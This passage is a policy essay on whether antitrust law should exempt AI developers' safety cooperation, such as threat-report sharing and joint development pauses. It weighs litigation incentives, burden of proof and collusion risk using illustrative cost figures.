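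A joint pause is different because rivalry is the reason firms want an agreement. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, rejects this reasoning in a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they are far enough ahead to simply slow down, without suspending antitrust law to "form a cartel". Felstead cites Anthropic's answer that a firm pausing alone would only change who is in front.

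Sacks may be right that the two firms have little to fear from anyone else, but each would still have to worry about the other. He even advises them to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Section 1 could forbid such an agreement between competitors, and encouragement from a presidential adviser would not stop the firms' subscribers from suing.

### Does a defence reassure anyone?

Felstead's argument about the cost of litigation also counts against the Schiff–Banks bill, because a firm might have to prove its defence at trial.

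The Just Security article uses the 2015 cyber-sharing act as evidence that a statute would give firms confidence. But under that act, firms need a cybersecurity purpose and may have others too, and a separate clause requires judges to dismiss covered suits promptly. Firms' experience with the act is therefore weaker evidence of how they would respond to a defence with a stricter test of motive and no such clause.

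Google's support is some evidence that the defence has value. The company knows what antitrust litigation costs, and its head of American government affairs said that the bill would give the industry "clear rules of the road". But Google gives up almost nothing by endorsing the bill publicly, and his statement was about threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks.

A defence can also protect a firm by discouraging people from suing. Suppose lawyers would have to spend $5 million on a case in return for a third of any damages, and they think the defence leaves them a 10 per cent chance of winning. A trebled claim of $6 million over a threat report would give them an expected fee of only $200,000, so they would not take the case. They probably would take a trebled claim of $540 million over a pause, because their expected fee would be $18 million.

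The bill should therefore reassure a lawyer who has to approve a routine warning about a jailbreak, because the claim would be small and the developer could prove most of its defence with the warning and a log of who read it. It would reassure a lawyer advising on a six-month pause much less, because millions of customers could sue together and the outcome would depend on the executives' motives.

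### Would firms use safety as a cover?

One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". For example, steel producers packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. This history does not show how often such abuse happens, but it is a good reason not to accept a safety justification without evidence.

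AI firms would have a financial motive for a joint slowdown even if it delayed some sales. Suppose that four developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, and that half of this is only to keep up with the others. If they all slow down for six months, each could save $5 billion without falling behind. For a developer with a steady income from existing models, that saving might be worth more than an earlier launch.

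Sacks argues that slowing down is already good business, because customers want reliable models and an AI-assisted cyberattack could expose the firms to huge product-liability claims. If he is right, some of the safety benefits would come without an agreement. His argument could also hurt firms that relied on the bill, because a plaintiff could say the firms paused to limit their liability. They would then have to argue that preventing the attack and avoiding the claims were the same purpose.

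According to an article in Just Security, the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". This is convincing for information sharing, because the U.S. Senate text requires internal controls and excludes price-fixing and boycotts. It is less convincing for pauses, because those exclusions don't cover them and customers may never hear about them.

A blanket immunity would make collusion easier still. But neither Felstead nor the Just Security article proposes one, and Felstead expressly rejects a "general dispensation" for AI firms. The collusion warning therefore applies most strongly to a design that the main scholarly advocates of a statute do not defend.

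### Can private suits catch what the government ignores?

An administration might overlook a harmful agreement because it wanted the result. According to the Just Security article, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. If officials had asked several developers for such limits, they would be unlikely to sue those developers for agreeing to extend them, even if the developers were also using the limits to charge the trusted partners more. The partners could sue even if the government did not.

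Earlier cases offer mixed support for private enforcement. The mushroom buyers defeated an exemption claim that the Justice Department had accepted, but the growers spent years defending a suit by Winn-Dixie that ended without liability.

Private plaintiffs are also poorly placed to judge safety. A subscriber can recover damages for a worse chatbot but gains nothing in court by showing that a pause protected a hospital. Mondaq's analysis warns that aggressive private litigants might try to punish AI firms for safety measures that regulators accept.

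Private plaintiffs may also sue the most open firms first. The *Buist* complaint relies on essays, posts and press reports, and the subscribers would have had much less evidence of a secret agreement. Congress could address this by requiring firms to publish a short description of any pause, without the technical details. Customers would then be as likely to learn about a quiet agreement as about one a chief executive had announced.

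Felstead's NCRPA proposal is a compromise. Customers could still sue over an unreasonable pause, but if the firms had given notice, customers could recover only their actual losses. This limit would discourage weak cases against sincere pauses, but also cases that might expose a sham.

### Which mistake is worse?

Some firms will avoid harmless cooperation if they have to prove that they acted for safety, because they doubt that they could prove it. If plaintiffs have to disprove the safety purpose instead, some harmful agreements will survive because the evidence of motive is missing or evenly balanced. Congress can reduce both mistakes, but not eliminate them, by requiring better records.

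Felstead worries more about lost cooperation, as does the Just Security article, which predicts that the next 20 months will bring dangers no company can handle alone. Ferguson, Gomez, and Hanley and Rao worry more about a harmful agreement passing as safety work. Kanter seems to doubt that much useful cooperation is at stake, since he thinks the law already allows it. Most of the Chamber's experts would accept some lost cooperation to avoid a bad statute that Congress might never fix.

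The bill's sponsors are harder to classify. They want more cooperation, but they chose to put the burden of proof on firms, accepting that some cooperation would be lost in doubtful cases. But once a firm has proved a good motive, they accept that customers may pay more or wait longer.

The better design may differ between exchanges and pauses. Suppose there are 100 agreements of each kind, and the evidence of purpose in each would be evenly balanced. Whichever side had the burden of proof would lose in court, so if firms had it, they would expect to lose and would not make the agreements.

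| 100 doubtful agreements | Benefit lost if firms have the burden | Harm done if plaintiffs have the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Threat exchanges: 90 useful ones worth $10 million each, 10 harmful ones costing $20 million each | $0.9 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Joint pauses: 60 useful ones worth $100 million each, 40 harmful ones costing $500 million each | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| The same pauses, if one of the 60 also prevents a $100 billion disaster | $106 billion | $20 billion |

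Given these figures, plaintiffs should bear the burden of proof for threat exchanges, because most exchanges are useful and a harmful one does limited damage while the firms can still compete on price and launch dates. The firms should bear the burden for ordinary pauses, because a sham pause takes a product away from every customer at once.

The last row reverses the result for pauses. On these assumptions, plaintiffs should bear the burden if each useful pause has more than about a 1-in-430 chance of preventing the disaster. Nobody can measure such a small probability with confidence. Someone who thinks frontier AI could soon cause a catastrophe will estimate the chance at well above that. Someone who expects a pause mainly to help Chinese labs catch up may put it at zero, or think the pause makes a disaster more likely.

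Courts would also see the harm from sham pauses far more often than the harm from deterring useful ones. Customers who lose money from a sham pause can sue and describe their losses to a judge. But when a lawyer talks two developers out of a useful pause, there is no agreement to sue over, and the people the pause might have protected will probably never hear of it.
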